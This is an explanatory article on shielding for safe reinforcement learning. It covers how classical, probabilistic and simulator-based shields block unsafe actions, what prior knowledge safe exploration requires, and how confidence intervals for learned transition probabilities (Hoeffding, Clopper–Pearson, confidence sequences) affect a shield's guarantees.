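# Shielding a learning agent when the dynamics that matter for safety are unknown

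## What a shield does and why it needs a model

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, called episodes, it adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation, to collect as much reward as it can. Programs trained this way play Go better than any human, and engineers have also applied the method to robots and self-driving cars.

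A shield checks each action a learning agent chooses before the agent carries it out, and blocks or replaces any that could lead to harm. To do this, it needs a way to predict what an action will lead to. The original design uses a model of the environment that someone wrote beforehand. Often no such model exists, so researchers have studied how to learn one from experience instead. It is easiest to see what a learned model must provide by looking first at shields that are given a model.

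The model is usually a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP lists the states the environment can be in, the actions available in each state and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone flying over a city map divided into cells. The cells are the states, and the actions are north, east, south and west. There is a southwest wind, so a drone that steers north from a cell near a building will reach the next cell north with probability *p* and drift northeast into the building with probability 1 − *p*.

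An agent normally starts without knowing these probabilities, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. On a real drone, a bad guess may destroy the drone or injure somebody underneath. Punishing crashes with negative reward is a weak remedy, because the agent has to crash to receive the punishment. The danger also continues after training. Könighofer and colleagues point out that even an agent acting on the best of its knowledge is not guaranteed to avoid unsafe choices. In an early experiment from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017), a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block, with a penalty for hitting a wall. Its reward rose steadily, but it was still crashing when the simulation ended. With a shield, the same learner never crashed and learned faster.

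### The classical shield

The shield in that experiment is the classical one, and Alshiekh and colleagues explain its construction with a 100-litre hot water tank. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second when the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second at all times. The agent must run the tank on as little heating energy as possible, and it has to learn how energy use depends on the water level.

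Building a shield begins with a safety specification, which here requires that the tank never overflow or run dry and that the valve, once switched, keep its setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The designers write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". Software then translates them into an automaton, a small state machine that enters an error state as soon as something breaks a rule.

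The designers also supply an abstraction, a coarse model of what the environment can do. For the tank, it contains little more than the flow ranges just given, and it leaves out probabilities and heating. The abstraction can be as crude as the designers like, as long as it includes everything the real tank can do.

Software then combines the automaton and the abstraction into a game between two players, the environment and the agent. The environment picks the next observation from those the abstraction allows. The agent picks the action, and loses if play reaches an error state. For the tank, this game has 602 states. An algorithm solves the game by working backwards from the error states. It marks those states, then marks every state in which, whatever action the agent picks, the environment has a response that leads to a marked state. It repeats this second step until it finds no new states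 to mark. From any unmarked state, the agent has at least one action that keeps it among the unmarked states whatever the environment does.

The shield is a table that lists, for each unmarked state, the actions with that property. The tank's table forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres while nothing flows out, so a tank at 94 litres could reach 100, and the specification requires the level to stay below 100. A monitor that checked only the present level would find nothing wrong at 94 litres. Detecting the danger requires calculating future levels, which is why the shield needs a model.

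The table can be applied before or after the agent chooses an action. A preemptive shield, or pre-shield, gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. The learning algorithm must be able to accept such a list, and several standard ones have versions that do. A post-posed shield, or post-shield, lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action with a permitted one if necessary. This works with any agent, including one that has finished training, but it complicates learning because the agent receives the reward for an action it did not choose. Alshiekh and colleagues consider either punishing the rejected action or crediting it with the reward its replacement earned. With either rule, the finished policy may still contain unsafe choices, so the shield has to remain in place after training.

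The classical shield has two proven guarantees. The first, correctness, is that no sequence of actions that passes the shield breaks the specification, and that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action. The second, minimal interference, is that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, taking that action creates a chance of a violation that no later choice could remove. A violation here means an actual visit to an unsafe state.

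Both guarantees hold only relative to the abstraction. If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the game counts as won for the agent from then on, and nothing more is required of the shield. The proof therefore does not cover a tank whose inlet delivers 3 litres per second. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach, and argue that it is unavoidable wherever the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment. That seems right, but it leaves open where the model comes from.

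### Permitting a small risk

A classical shield blocks any action that could go wrong, however improbable the failure. For a drone in gusty wind, this may rule out nearly every useful route or leave no permitted action. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues therefore put probabilities back into the model in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), so that the shield could compare the risks of different actions.

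The risk of an action is the probability of reaching an unsafe state after taking it, on the assumption that the agent behaves as safely as possible from then on. Written out for a state *s*, an action *a* and a horizon of *h* steps:

risk(*s*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × *m*(*s′*, *h* − 1)

The sum runs over the possible next states *s′*. *P* is the transition probability from the MDP, and *m* is the lowest probability that any policy can achieve of reaching an unsafe state from *s′* within the remaining steps. Software called a model checker computes these values backwards, one step at a time. The horizon is finite because, given unlimited time, even a very rare accident becomes almost certain, and a shield with an infinite horizon would again block nearly everything.

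A shield also needs a rule for how much risk to allow. Könighofer and colleagues use an absolute limit, permitting an action if its risk is at most, say, 5%. The 2018 shield uses a relative limit, permitting an action if its risk multiplied by a factor δ between 0 and 1 does not exceed the risk of the safest available action. The relative limit always permits at least one action, even in a state where every action is risky. An absolute limit may permit none in such a state, so the designer has to add a fallback, such as braking or taking the least risky action.

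Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, where the unsafe event is being caught by a ghost. They took the maze and the rules as given and estimated how the ghosts move by counting their moves in small practice mazes. Their model kept only the safety-relevant dynamics, the part of the environment's behaviour that decides whether an action can lead to an unsafe state. It left out everything that matters only for the score, such as which dots remain, which cut the model of one maze from about 10^50 states to about 10^12. Over 300 training episodes with one ghost, the agent won 4% of its games without the shield and 84% with it. With three ghosts the figures were 1% and 7%, and with four the agent never won, although the shield still improved its score. The shield covered only the next ten steps, too few to keep several ghosts from surrounding the agent. Computing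 it for the largest maze took nearly six hours on a single processor core.

### A robot beside a ledge

Suppose a robot has to cross a room and can take either a short path beside a ledge or a long detour. On the short path, it slips and falls with probability 3% and otherwise reaches safe floor. The detour carries no risk. The designer has set an absolute limit of 5% on the probability of falling.

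On the short path, the robot has a 0.03 probability of falling, which is an unsafe state with risk 1, and a 0.97 probability of reaching safe floor, where its lowest future risk is 0. The path's risk is therefore 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0 = 0.03. This is below 0.05, so the shield permits the path, and the agent can learn whether the time saved is worth the risk. A classical shield would block the path because a fall is possible. The relative rule would also block it for any δ above zero, because the safest alternative has a risk of 0 and the rule then rejects any action with a positive risk.

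Könighofer and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which wind had a 5% chance of displacing a drone at each step and the horizon was 20 steps. With risk limits of 3% and 5%, the drone learned to fly between two buildings, staying slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone did, while with a limit of 0% it flew around them. The drones allowed some risk learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the one allowed none.

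However, the limit applies to each action separately, so risk can accumulate across actions the shield permits. A second ledge further along the route might have the same 3% risk of a fall and its own detour. At the first ledge, the shield would compute a risk of 3%, because the robot could still take the detour at the second. At the second ledge, it would compute 3% again, because the robot would already have passed the first. The shield would therefore permit both short paths, and a robot that took both would fall with probability 1 − 0.97², or about 5.9%.

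Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield design entirely avoids this problem. Suppose the agent is sent at random to one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit on total risk is 50%. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one room is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to end in disaster. When the agent proposes the fatal action in the left room, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in the right one. Blocking the action may therefore interfere with an acceptable policy, while permitting it in both rooms fails to cap the risk. Correctness and minimal interference are compatible when the limit is zero, but for any limit strictly between 0 and 1 there are environments where no shield has both. Heck and colleagues construct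 shields that do cap the total risk, but they sometimes block acceptable policies and are also computed from a known MDP.

Without the 3% figure, the robot still has its map, the position of the ledge and the 5% limit, but it has no value for *P* and so cannot calculate a risk to compare with the limit. If the designer guesses 3% and a dusty floor makes the true figure 8%, the shield will let the robot exceed the limit on every crossing, and nothing in its calculations will reveal the error. Guessing too high would send the robot on the detour unnecessarily. The classical shield is safe because it needs to know only that a fall is possible, but it permanently rules out the short path. Measuring the probability by experiment would require the robot to walk beside the ledge and risk falling.

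### A simulator in place of a model

A shield can sometimes use a simulator when no one has written a model. The rules of an Atari game, for example, are buried in its machine code, but anyone can run the game in an emulator, save its state and try out a move. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2021) uses an emulator in this way. Before each action, bounded prescience shielding runs the emulator forward to look for a continuation that stays safe for a fixed number of steps, *H*. The agent takes its most preferred action among those that begin such a continuation. If there are none, it keeps its original choice.

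The researchers wrote 43 safety properties for some thirty games, ranging from not losing a life to not letting a gun overheat, and tested well-known trained agents on them. All of the agents violated 24 of the properties, and only 4 held for every agent. A shield that looked five steps ahead, applied to two of these agents, eliminated violations of the properties that depend only on the last few moves. It did not help with many others. For one agent, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run, with or without the shield.

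A shield can look only a limited number of steps ahead, because the number of paths it may have to check grows exponentially. With *n* actions available, there are up to *n^H* paths over *H* steps. An Atari controller has 18 actions, so five steps can mean almost 1.9 million paths. The shield usually checks far fewer, because it tries the agent's own plan first and searches for alternatives only if that plan fails. But a short look-ahead can miss dangers that are far off. In the bowling game, hundreds of frames pass between a bad throw and the moment the ball misses the pins. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a robot that can see only two squares ahead. It steers around a vat of acid next to it, then steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into another.

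The computation required also limits when the method can be used, because training takes a great many steps and the method runs a search before each one. Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) note in the slides of a talk, *Theory and Applications of Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, that in most cases bounded prescience shielding is practical only after training, and then only for short horizons. Giacobbe and colleagues likewise applied it to agents that had finished learning. Used this way, the method doesn't protect the agent during training, when it makes its worst mistakes. A robot in a real building may also have no faithful simulator to run, and having to build one brings back the original problem in another form.

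### What current tools ask for

Recent work has made shields stronger and easier to use, but they still need a model. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Le Court et al., 2025) gives a strict guarantee for both training and deployment when the safety dynamics of the MDP are known. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents tempestpy, a Python library that connects a shield generator to the interface most reinforcement-learning programs use. The paper's sample code builds a shield in a few lines, which specify a model file, a query for the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, and a limit of 0.05. The user also writes a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model.

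Only a few lines are needed because the work is in the model file. Pranger and Könighofer call building faithful models a "formidable challenge". For one family of environments, their own grid worlds, the library writes the model automatically, because the environment's definition already contains every probability. In their slippery-cliff example, the agent slips north or south on certain tiles with probability 0.1, and the library copies that figure from the environment's program into the model used for shielding. The library also has to list every state of the model individually, which limits it to small state spaces. For an environment outside this family, the user has to write the model by hand and know which probabilities to enter.

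## Stating what counts as unsafe and what is known beforehand

If nobody knows the probabilities, an agent can try to learn them by acting and recording what happens. This requires less work from the user than writing a model by hand, but the user must still specify at least which states are unsafe. If the agent must avoid every accident while it learns, it needs more information than that before it starts.

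### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

Suppose two environments differ only in the effect of one action the agent has not tried, which earns a large reward in the first environment and destroys the agent in the second. The agent's observations so far don't distinguish the environments, so whatever algorithm it uses, it must try the action with the same probability *q* in both. It is then destroyed with probability *q* in the second environment and misses the reward with probability 1 − *q* in the first. Only *q* = 0 rules out destruction, and it also rules out the reward.

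Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove a result for a version in which the agent can always decline to act. In each of *T* rounds, it either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Abstaining gives it no information about what committing would have earned.

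Suppose an agent faces 100 rounds, all in situations far from those the policy is known to handle. Committing earns 1 every time in the good case and −99 every time in the bad case. An agent that commits even once loses at least 99 in the bad case, while one that never commits misses out on 100 in the good case. If a coin toss decides which case holds, the average loss is at least about 50 either way. Liaw and Plaut show that if the situations get further from familiar ones as the number of rounds *T* grows, this loss grows in proportion to *T* for any algorithm.

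Earlier work on safe exploration makes the same point less formally. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that an agent exploring at random has to visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, call safe exploration "hopeless" unless the agent starts somewhere safe. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) treats the problem in terms of reward, showing that an agent guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in every environment has to keep trying everything, which eventually destroys or incapacitates it in a dangerous environment.

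The argument rules out a guarantee of both safety and good reward for an agent that starts with no information. It does not rule out zero violations in general. An agent that knows one safe action can repeat it forever, and a classical shield prevents all violations because its abstraction describes in advance what could go wrong.

One response is to accept some damage and limit it. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021) considers a row of slot machines, some of which occasionally cause damage. The algorithm keeps playing and discards a machine the first time it causes damage. It never discards a safe machine and eventually finds every unsafe one. The expected time to find them all is finite if each unsafe machine causes damage with at least some minimum probability. Each unsafe machine causes damage once before it is discarded, which may be acceptable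 if the damage is a scratched bumper but not if it is a fall that destroys the robot.

### What researchers assume instead

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, for instance because the environment resets after each episode. This assumption holds in a simulator but not for a physical robot that could fall off a ledge.

An agent can also ask for help. Plaut and colleagues study an agent that knows nothing about its environment but can ask a mentor what to do when a situation is unlike any it has met before. They prove that its performance approaches the mentor's while it asks less and less often, provided that what it learns in one state carries over to similar states. Some such condition is necessary. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show that in general an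 algorithm either keeps asking constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

Without a mentor, the agent needs a safe place to start and some reason to believe that nearby places are safe too. Turchetta and colleagues study a rover that knows where each move will take it but not which locations are safe. It starts in a small area known to be safe and measures a safety value at each location it visits. They assume that this value is smooth, meaning that it cannot change faster than a known rate. Suppose that values of 0 or more are safe and that the value can change by at most 2 per metre. If the value here is at least 6, every point within 3 metres is safe. The rover moves to such a point only if it can also get back, since a crater floor might be safe to stand on but impossible to leave. It then measures again and extends the safe area.

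This caution reduces the reward the agent can earn. A rover that extends its safe area step by step will never reach a good site surrounded by dangerous ground. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) notes that an agent likewise cannot hope to discover a safe policy that is cut off from the ones it knows, because it would have to try possibly unsafe policies on the way.

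The starting point can also be a policy. García and Fernández begin with a safe but mediocre one and add small random changes to its actions. When the agent reaches a state too far from any in its memory, the original policy takes over. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) takes its cautious policy from earlier data or a simulator. Before each action, the algorithm adds the safety cost incurred so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the agent takes that action and then follows the cautious policy. If the total would reach a fixed budget, the cautious policy acts instead.

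Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, start from a nominal model, which is a best guess at the dynamics, and a bound on how wrong it can be. They also assume that at least one policy is safe under all dynamics within that bound. The safety guarantee depends on this bound being correct, so if the nominal model comes from a simulator, the bound has to cover the whole gap between simulation and reality.

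### What each kind of shield needs

Shields for unknown dynamics rely on similar assumptions, but some require much less than others. The least demanding need only safety labels, which indicate whether the state just reached is unsafe. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced one such method, latent shielding. Another is Goodall and Belardinelli's approximate model-based shielding (AMBS). Both learn the dynamics from experience, and AMBS also learns its backup policy, which acts when the shield rejects an action. By the argument above, such an agent must learn about some dangers by running into them. Goodall and Belardinelli accept that there are few guarantees early in training, and their shielded agent committed more than 10,000 violations in each of five Atari games.

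*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the user also knows which transitions are possible in the environment (its graph), but not how probable they are. In the ledge example, the user would know that the robot can fall from the short path, and the agent would learn how often it does.

Knowing the graph is valuable because counting alone can never show that a transition is impossible. If the robot had a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling each time it walked a path, it would still have a 90% chance of walking it 1,000 times without falling. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires either the graph or a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition. If the user knows that every possible transition has a probability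 of at least 1%, then the chance of a possible fall never occurring in 1,000 walks is at most about 1 in 23,000. Either way, the method also needs earlier data or a simulator, because it constructs the shield before the agent starts training.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, assume a simple backup controller and a safe region that the system never leaves while this controller is in charge. They also assume that the dynamics are smooth and that random disturbances stay within known limits. The agent learns how the system behaves outside the region, and the shield lets the system go there as long as the backup controller can very probably bring it back.

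| What the user supplies | What the method learns | Example | What must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety labels only | The dynamics and how to predict the labels | He and colleagues; Goodall and Belardinelli (AMBS) | The labels, and the learned model once the shield relies on it |
| The graph of possible transitions | Their probabilities | Brorholt and colleagues | The graph leaves out no transition that can occur |
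| A lower bound on any nonzero probability | The graph and the probabilities | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | No possible transition is rarer than the bound |
| A simulator or earlier data | A model or a cautious policy, before training starts | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues; Wendl and colleagues | The simulator or data match the real environment closely enough |
| Nominal dynamics with unknown disturbances or errors | How the real dynamics differ from the nominal ones | Vignola and colleagues | The errors stay within the stated bound |
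| A backup controller and a region it never leaves | The dynamics outside that region | Goodall and Belardinelli (recovery-based shielding) | The controller really does keep the system in the region |

Every method in the table also needs some statement of what is unsafe, whether as labels, a formula or a cost.

### Bounded safety

AMBS states its safety requirement in three parts: a formula Ψ that says what a safe state is, a horizon *n* and a tolerance Δ. The formula combines simple facts about a single state. For a self-driving car, Goodall and Belardinelli give this example:

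Ψ = ¬collision ∧ (red-light ⇒ stop)

The symbol ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "if … then". A state satisfies Ψ if the car is not in a collision and is stopped when the light is red. A car moving through a green light or waiting at a red one satisfies Ψ, but a car moving through a red light violates it even if the road is empty.

Now fix the policy the car is following and consider the random sequence of states *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ that it produces from the present state *s*. The state *s* satisfies Δ-bounded safety if

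Pr(*s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ all satisfy Ψ | *s*₀ = *s*) ≥ 1 − Δ

With *n* = 30, Δ = 0.1 and ten steps per second, the car must have at least a 90% chance of getting through the next three seconds without hitting anything or running a red light.

The definition depends on the agent's policy. The risk calculation in the previous section assumed that the agent would behave as safely as possible after the action being assessed, whereas AMBS assumes that it will keep following its task policy, the one it is training to earn reward. Suppose a car is approaching a red light and its task policy does not yet brake for it. Under the AMBS definition, the shield should intervene as soon as the light comes within the horizon. A shield that assumed the safest behaviour would let the car continue until it was almost too late to stop.

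Ψ describes one state at a time, so it cannot directly express a rule about history, such as the water tank's requirement that the valve keep its setting for three seconds. The designer has to add the missing history to the state, for instance as a timer. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do this systematically by running an automaton alongside the environment, much as a classical shield does.

Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. instead limit the expected total cost of an episode, which is weaker than bounded safety in one respect. If each unsafe step costs 1 and the limit is 1, a policy could meet the limit by avoiding unsafe states in 99 episodes out of 100 and spending 100 steps in them in the other. Bounded safety limits the probability of any violation within the horizon, although it does not distinguish a brief violation from a long one.

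### Choosing the horizon and the tolerance

The robot on the conveyor belt in the previous section ended up in the acid because the acid was still beyond the shield's horizon at the last moment the shield could have helped. Once the robot is on the belt, every future ends in the vat, and He and colleagues call a violation in such a state inevitable. The horizon must therefore be at least as long as the longest delay between the last action that could prevent a violation and the violation. If the belt takes eight steps to reach the vat, the shield must look nine steps ahead, counting the step onto the belt.

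For a car, the braking time gives a first estimate of the horizon needed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs four seconds and 40 metres to stop. At ten steps per second, a horizon of 30 steps covers only the first three seconds, in which the braking car travels 37.5 metres. If a wall is 39 metres ahead, a shield that checks immediate braking over this horizon detects no collision, even though the car can no longer avoid one. With a horizon of 40 steps, the shield would detect the collision.

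A longer horizon makes the same tolerance stricter. If each step carries an independent risk of violation, a tolerance of 0.1 allows a risk of about 0.35% per step over 30 steps but only about 0.035% over 300. A designer who changes *n* therefore needs to reconsider Δ. With a learned model, prediction errors also build up more over a long horizon. He and colleagues used 15 steps for latent shielding, and AMBS uses 30. In the Atari experiments each step lasted four frames, so 30 steps is about two seconds of play. The section "Training the agent while the shield is still learning" covers the effect of the horizon in experiments.

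In recovery-based shielding, the horizon is the time the backup controller has to return the system to the safe region. If the return would take longer, the shield treats the state as unrecoverable and intervenes, even if the controller would eventually have succeeded. Too short a horizon therefore makes this shield overcautious, which is safer than missing dangers, as an ordinary look-ahead shield would. This advantage requires a backup controller and a safe region to be available beforehand.

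The tolerance Δ should depend on how bad a violation is. Goodall and Belardinelli set Δ to 0.1 in their Atari experiments, where the worst outcome is a lost game. For a real car, a 10% chance of a collision every few seconds would be unacceptable. But a Δ close to zero can stop the agent from exploring enough to learn its task. A single Δ for the whole formula also applies the same tolerance to running an empty red light and hitting a pedestrian, so it may be better to write separate formulas with separate tolerances. The tolerance applies to one window of *n* steps, and "How far the estimated risk can be trusted" explains how the risk adds up over a whole run.

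If no action in a state meets the tolerance, Brorholt and colleagues permit the safest available action and any others whose probability of staying safe is within a set margin of that of the safest action.

### Who supplies the labels, and what if they are wrong

Goodall and Belardinelli describe their labels as "expert labelling". In their experiments, the labels came from safety properties that Giacobbe and colleagues had written for Atari games. For the submarine game *Seaquest*, the property requires the submarine to avoid being hit, to avoid running out of oxygen and to surface only with a rescued diver aboard. On a physical robot, some labels might come from a contact sensor and others from a person reviewing recordings.

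He and colleagues point out that labels are a weaker requirement than an abstraction of the environment. Recognising that a robot has fallen is much easier than predicting when it will. But a yes-or-no label gives no warning, because it remains "safe" until the robot goes over the ledge, while a measurement such as the distance to the edge shrinks as the robot approaches. The rover of Turchetta and colleagues can avoid dangers it has never encountered partly because it measures such a graded value.

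Labels can be incomplete. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that engineers can often prevent catastrophes by hard-coding rules against them, but that this becomes harder as agents grow more autonomous and their environments more complex. The driving formula above does not mention pavements, so a car could satisfy it while driving onto an empty pavement to get around a queue. The shield would permit this no matter how accurate its model was, and if the shortcut saved time, training would encourage it.

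Labels can also be wrong, and even a low rate of false alarms can make the shield reject safe actions. During look-ahead, the shield predicts the labels of simulated states, usually with a neural network. Suppose the network wrongly marks 1% of safe states as unsafe, independently at each step. Over 30 steps, about 26% of safe futures would contain at least one false alarm. With a tolerance of 0.1, the shield would reject nearly every action. Real errors tend to cluster in similar states, so the shield would more likely keep the agent out of particular parts of the environment. AMBS predicts a continuous cost instead of a yes-or-no label, which lets the network spread its uncertainty over several consecutive states.

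False alarms can also perpetuate themselves. He et al. describe a network that happens to mark every state as unsafe at first. The shield then keeps the agent from exploring, so the agent never collects the data that would correct the network. Their remedy is to keep the shield off until the network's label predictions stop improving, which leaves the agent unprotected in the meantime.

More data can correct a network that predicts the labels badly, but not a mistake in the labels. If the expert has marked a dangerous state as safe, the network will learn to label it safe, and the shield will let the agent go there. Tests usually use the same labels to count violations, so they will not count these visits.

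## Learning transition probabilities with error bounds

Suppose a designer can list the states and actions of an environment but does not know the transition probabilities. The designer can estimate them by counting. If an agent takes action *a* in state *s* on *N* occasions and reaches *s′* on *k* of them, the estimated probability of that transition is *k*/*N*. A robot that falls on 3 of its first 100 trips along the ledge has an estimated 3% chance of falling. This is below the 5% limit, so a shield that relies on the estimate permits the short path.

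### Why the count alone misleads

Statisticians call a single figure like this 3% a point estimate. A path whose true risk exceeds the limit can easily produce an estimate within it. If the true risk were 6%, the robot would still have a 44% chance of falling five times or fewer in 100 trips, and the shield would then permit the path.

A shield makes many such judgements, and the agent learns to exploit the ones that are wrong. Suppose the room had ten short paths, each with a true risk of 6%, and the robot tried each of them 100 times. The shield would have a 99.7% chance of permitting at least one of them. An agent that earns more reward on short paths would then learn to use whichever ones the shield had wrongly permitted.

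In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in a setting without shielding. They computed policies on learned models and compared their predicted performance with how they did in the true environment. Policies based on point estimates were especially likely to do worse than predicted. Policies that allowed for a range of possible probabilities usually did at least as well as predicted. In one test, the agent could bet six times, with a 20% chance of winning each bet, so the best policy was not to bet. Only the learner that used point estimates played badly, and it needed almost 10,000 games to recover.

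### Three ways to calculate an interval

The usual remedy is to replace the point estimate with an interval. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true probability at least 95% of the time over many repetitions of the whole experiment. A robust shield evaluates the action using the worst value in the interval.

The simplest procedure uses Hoeffding's inequality. After *N* tries, the chance that the observed frequency exceeds the true probability by η or more is at most e^(−2*N*η²). Ashok, Kretínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, set this expression equal to the error they are willing to accept and solve for the width. Doing the same for errors in both directions, with a total error probability of α, gives

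η = √( ln(2/α) / (2*N*) )

The interval runs from *k*/*N* − η to *k*/*N* + η, cut off at 0 and 1. With 3 falls in 100 trips and α = 0.05, η is 13.6 percentage points, so the robot's chance of falling could be anything up to 16.6%. With 30 falls in 1,000 trips, the upper end is 7.3%. Halving η takes four times as many trips, because η is proportional to 1/√*N*. At the same rate of falls, the robot would need about 4,600 trips to bring the upper end below 5%.

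Hoeffding's formula takes no account of *k*. It gives the same width for a rare event as for a coin toss, although the frequency of a rare event varies much less. The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids this waste by using the exact distribution of the count:

lower end = Beta⁻¹(α/2; *k*, *N* − *k* + 1)

upper end = Beta⁻¹(1 − α/2; *k* + 1, *N* − *k*)

Here Beta⁻¹(*q*; *a*, *b*) is the point below which a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b* has a fraction *q* of its probability. Standard statistics software can compute it. The lower end is 0 if *k* = 0, and the upper end is 1 if *k* = *N*. For the robot, the upper end is the risk of falling at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of falling three times or fewer.

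With 3 falls in 100 trips, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a fall is about 0.6% to 8.5%, so a robust shield with a 5% limit blocks the path. With 30 falls in 1,000 trips, the interval is about 2.0% to 4.3%, so the shield permits the path. A shield that used only the point estimate of 3% would permit it in both cases.

This caution can make a robust shield block acceptable paths when data is scarce. After 100 trips, the upper end is below 5% only if the robot has never fallen. A path with a true risk of 3% is acceptable, but it has less than a 5% chance of producing such a record, so the shield would nearly always block it.

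Suilen and colleagues propose a third procedure, linearly updating intervals. It starts from a prior interval from *L* to *U* and a strength *n*, which acts as a number of imaginary earlier tries. New data change the ends to

*L′* = (*nL* + *k*) / (*n* + *N*)

*U′* = (*nU* + *k*) / (*n* + *N*)

The update of *L* uses the higher of two strengths if every outcome's observed frequency is at least the lower end of its interval. The update of *U* uses the higher strength if no outcome's observed frequency exceeds the upper end of its interval. If its condition fails, an update uses the lower strength, which gives the new data more weight and can widen the interval again. After the updates, both strengths grow by *N*.

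| Estimator | 3 falls in 100 | 30 falls in 1,000 | Guarantee from finite data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate *k*/*N* | 3% | 3% | No |
| Hoeffding, 95% | 0–16.6% | 0–7.3% | Yes |
| Clopper–Pearson, 95% | 0.6–8.5% | 2.0–4.3% | Yes |
| Linearly updating | 2.7–11.8% | 3.0–4.0% | No |

The last row uses the default settings of Suilen and colleagues, a prior interval from 0.01% to 99.99% with strengths of 5 and 10, and treats all the trips as one batch. The method learns quickly, and in their experiments it was the first to find an optimal policy in every environment. But its intervals can shrink faster than the evidence justifies. After 300 falls in 10,000 trips, the interval would be only about 0.1 percentage points wide, while the observed frequency would typically differ from the true probability by 0.17 points. The interval would therefore miss the true probability more often than it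 contained it. The proof shows only that the interval converges to the true probability as the data grow without limit.

### Many intervals, checked many times

A shield needs an interval for every transition, and all the intervals must be correct at once. With 1,000 separate 95% intervals, up to 50 would miss the true probability on average. The standard solution, the union bound, divides the permitted error among the transitions. To be 95% confident in all 1,000 intervals together, the designer must set α to 0.00005 for each. This raises the Clopper–Pearson upper end for 30 falls in 1,000 trips from 4.3% to about 5.8%, so the shield blocks the path again.

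Both kinds of interval are also valid only if the designer fixes the number of tries in advance. A designer who recalculates the interval after every batch of trips and stops as soon as the path passes gives a dangerous path many chances to look safe. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this problem affects all the standard intervals. For some true probabilities, an interval recalculated forever at the same high confidence level is certain to exclude the true value eventually. They found this mistake in most earlier work that repeatedly samples an MDP to verify its properties.

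Their solution is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct together with the stated probability, however long the series runs. The designer can therefore check the data at any time and stop when the result is good enough. The sequences also exploit the overlap between successive samples, and the resulting tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best. A shield that updates its intervals during training needs this joint guarantee ("Training the agent while the shield is still learning"), unlike one computed once from a fixed number of samples.

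### Transitions that have never occurred

Counting can never show that a transition is impossible, so the interval for one that has never occurred always extends a little above zero. A robust shield plans for the worst case in that interval, and over many steps even a small probability can add up to a large risk. Suppose the robot takes 1,000 steps along an ordinary corridor without falling. The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of a fall is then 0 to 0.37% per step. At 0.37%, the robot would have a 97.5% chance of falling during its next 1,000 steps, so the shield would keep it out of a safe corridor.

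Knowing the transition graph, or a minimum probability for every possible transition, can remove this problem. If the graph has no transition from the corridor to a fall, the risk there is exactly zero. If the designer instead knows a minimum, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add up the lower ends of the intervals for all the outcomes observed so far. When the sum exceeds 1 minus the minimum, the remaining probability is too small for another outcome to be possible.

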